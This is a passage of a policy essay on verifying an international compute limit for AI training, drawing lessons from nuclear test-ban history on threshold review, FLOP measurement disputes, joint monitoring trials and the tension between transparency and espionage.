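The other remedy is to restrict research on efficient training, as the draft does, although inspectors could not fully check compliance. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett 2026), argues that governments would need a restriction of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. So even a treaty built around a measurable limit might need a rule that nobody can fully verify, like the 1996 treaty's ban on tests too small to detect.

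Kilotons were also an imperfect measure of military value, since the United States kept deploying warheads well above the 150 kt test limit. But designers relied partly on decades of earlier tests to do this, and the limit did not lose most of its effect within three years.

### Early estimates can be badly wrong

In 1959, Carl Romney estimated from very little data that hundreds of earthquakes a year could be mistaken for nuclear tests, when almost none could. Negotiators on AI would have equally little data for some of their most important estimates. For example, there have been only limited tests of satellite searches for small data centres and of software that recognises training runs.

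This is a reason to revise the limit on a schedule. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a vote of the full parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that this power does not determine what the new threshold should be, and suggests recalibrating it with tests of models' abilities.

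A treaty could require a technical body to run yearly tests on the most capable models that developers had trained below the limit. If any of them exceeded an agreed danger level, the limit would fall within 90 days unless the parties voted to keep it.

Regular review may still come too late. Romney's mistake helped to prevent a complete ban, but seismologists had time to correct it because earthquakes did not change. A mistake about AI in the other direction might be permanent. Barnett notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and that no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. He thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, and advises them to act early. His argument supports starting with a low limit that governments can relax later, whereas most review clauses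 start with one that governments would have to tighten.

### Disputes over measurement

Although the 150 kt limit was a clear number, the superpowers argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it. A limit in FLOP could cause similar disputes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the methods for measuring compute in different types of system are unclear.

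Suppose an outside agency knows that a company ran 1,000 H100s for 29 days. The company says its chips did useful work at 30 percent of their rated speed, which gives 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP and makes the run legal. A rival government assumes 50 percent and calculates 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be a violation. If the company used the faster, less precise arithmetic that the draft treaty assumes, the total could reach 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 2.5 times the total at the speed used in the table, and exceeds the factor of two that American officials allowed for Soviet yields.

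The comparison with seismology is imperfect, though, because American analysts could not look inside the mantle, whereas engineers can count a chip's operations exactly if the operator lets them. A good definition and access to the records would settle most arguments about FLOP. Daley identifies some that would remain, such as how to add up a run spread over several companies or countries. Distillation is another problem, because a small model may owe much of its ability to the computing somebody else used to train a larger one.

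The treaty would need an annex that states how to count each kind of arithmetic and whether to include the computing that generates training data. It could also require a shared calibration run, in which technicians from both sides would run the same published training program on one declared cluster in each country, then compare the operator's count with estimates from power use and network traffic. Operators would have to keep their records for several years so that inspectors could apply a better method to old runs, as seismologists did with old Soviet tests.

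### Joint trials before a treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts tested monitoring methods for two decades before its work went into the 1996 treaty, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 came before ratification of the 150 kt limit. Daley wants governments to test monitoring methods for AI in the same way, and to establish what the instruments can do before negotiators commit to positions. Chip makers, cloud companies and laboratories would take part, at first perhaps through unofficial exercises. There is a precedent for such exercises in the environmental group that put seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1986.

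A short agreement on trials could have each government offer one data centre and run a series of jobs there, some above an agreed size and some below. The other side's monitors would have to tell them apart, and both governments would publish the error rates. In some rounds the host would try to deceive the monitors, since a test with an honest operator is weak evidence of how they would do against a hostile one. Daley adds that the two sides should agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to simulate.

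Joint trials cannot make governments want an agreement. The seismologists in Geneva worked through most of the 1980s while the Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing. Daley concedes that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint, and that the seismologists had arms control institutions to work within. The stronger case for early trials is practical. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, so governments that wait until an agreement is politically possible may have few methods ready to use.

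### Who reopens the scope

Seismologists could identify underground tests of a few kilotons by the late 1960s, but governments didn't agree to ban them until nearly thirty years later. The 1974 treaty committed its parties to further talks but set no deadline, because Kissinger refused one. Underground tests remained exempt until governments had political reasons to ban them.

An AI treaty could be written to discourage inaction. Its limit could fall by a fixed factor each year unless the parties voted to stop it, so a government that wanted a looser limit would have to argue for it. But if the schedule assumed gains of 3 times a year and the true rate were 6, the limit would still be eight times too high after three years. The treaty could also list what it exempts, such as the computing used to run finished models, and set a date for a conference on each exemption.

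However, governments can also use flexible rules to weaken limits. Baker mentions that negotiators of the nuclear safeguards worried about this. States may also refuse to sign a treaty whose obligations grow automatically, or may withdraw when the limit begins to constrain them. A fixed limit that major powers accept could then do more good than a falling one they reject, at least for the few years before it becomes ineffective.

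### Better monitoring and the fear of spying

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley argues that better monitoring can also make agreement harder. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's theory that monitoring under an arms agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes easier to attack or outcompete.

Coe and Vaynman express the deterrence requirement mathematically. A state will keep an agreement that has no inspections if

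δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what a cheat gains from a finished weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period is λ, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain.

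The more the weapon is worth to the cheat, the higher the chance of detection has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. A 22 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter an attempt if the weapon is worth 40 to the cheat, but the chance has to be 89 percent if it is worth 100. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive would therefore demand much more monitoring than one that does not. Daley doubts that a country with such a lead would join at all.

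More monitoring usually means more access, which can conflict with the security requirement that inspections not expose a country's secrets. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty included a sensor at one factory that showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

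Inspectors at a data centre could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. States must also consider what future AI systems could extract from stored records. Daley expects them to respond by restricting access, which would leave more uncertainty. Opponents at home would use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which would increase the fear of spying. He concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

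The test bans support only part of this argument. Better seismometers abroad did not threaten Soviet secrets, because they recorded little except earthquakes and explosions. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, likewise argues that tools that work from outside a country make agreements more likely, while tools that need access help only if the monitored state can confirm that they collect nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. On this view, better satellite searches for data centres would help an AI treaty, while better software for analysing a laboratory's records might hurt it.

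Daley also relies on Nancy Gallagher, who gives more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman disagree. They think domestic opponents can block agreements only because the conflict between transparency and security is usually severe. The dispute over Soviet yields fits Gallagher's account better, because the Reagan administration demanded more access to the test sites than accurate measurement required.

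Daley's argument can't be tested on an AI treaty, because none exists. But a recent case shows that secrecy can be a problem even with a willing company. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could see the redacted evidence, but the public had to rely on METR's judgment.

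Coe and Vaynman suggest a trusted third party of this kind as one way to reconcile transparency and security. They warn that it works only while both sides trust it, and note that American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Daley instead proposes "filterability", under which a treaty would specify exactly what each monitoring channel can reveal, require leak tests for each channel, and let the inspected state audit what inspectors kept. He describes the idea that this could work against a determined government as a conjecture.

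### What else differs from nuclear testing

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth whether or not the tester cooperates, but no comparable signal reveals a training run to other countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless take the test-ban network as a model. They propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections when something looks wrong. Much of that data would have to come from companies and agencies in the monitored country. In 1958 the West refused to depend in this way on seismic stations that the Soviet Union ran alone.

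Commercial use makes the problem worse. Test ban negotiators had to deal with peaceful nuclear explosions, but these were rare and planned long in advance. AI chips serve millions of customers every day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the civilian uses of a technology affect the chances of limiting its military ones. By Daley's account of the paper, those chances depend on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. He places AI between missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer or a weapon. Aircraft in the 1920s may be a closer parallel than nuclear tests. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify the boundary between civilian and military aviation.

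AI also changes faster than arms control institutions usually work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI development at 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997. The seismologists in Geneva had twenty years to design their network. If training efficiency tripled every year for that long, a fixed threshold would weaken by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

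AI training runs also have to be detected sooner than nuclear tests. A state that learns of a nuclear test a week later can still respond before the tester has built and deployed a new weapon. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett, a few chips can run it. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the model gives "information, not a warning". Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, half the time the 1996 treaty allows for inspectors to reach the country.
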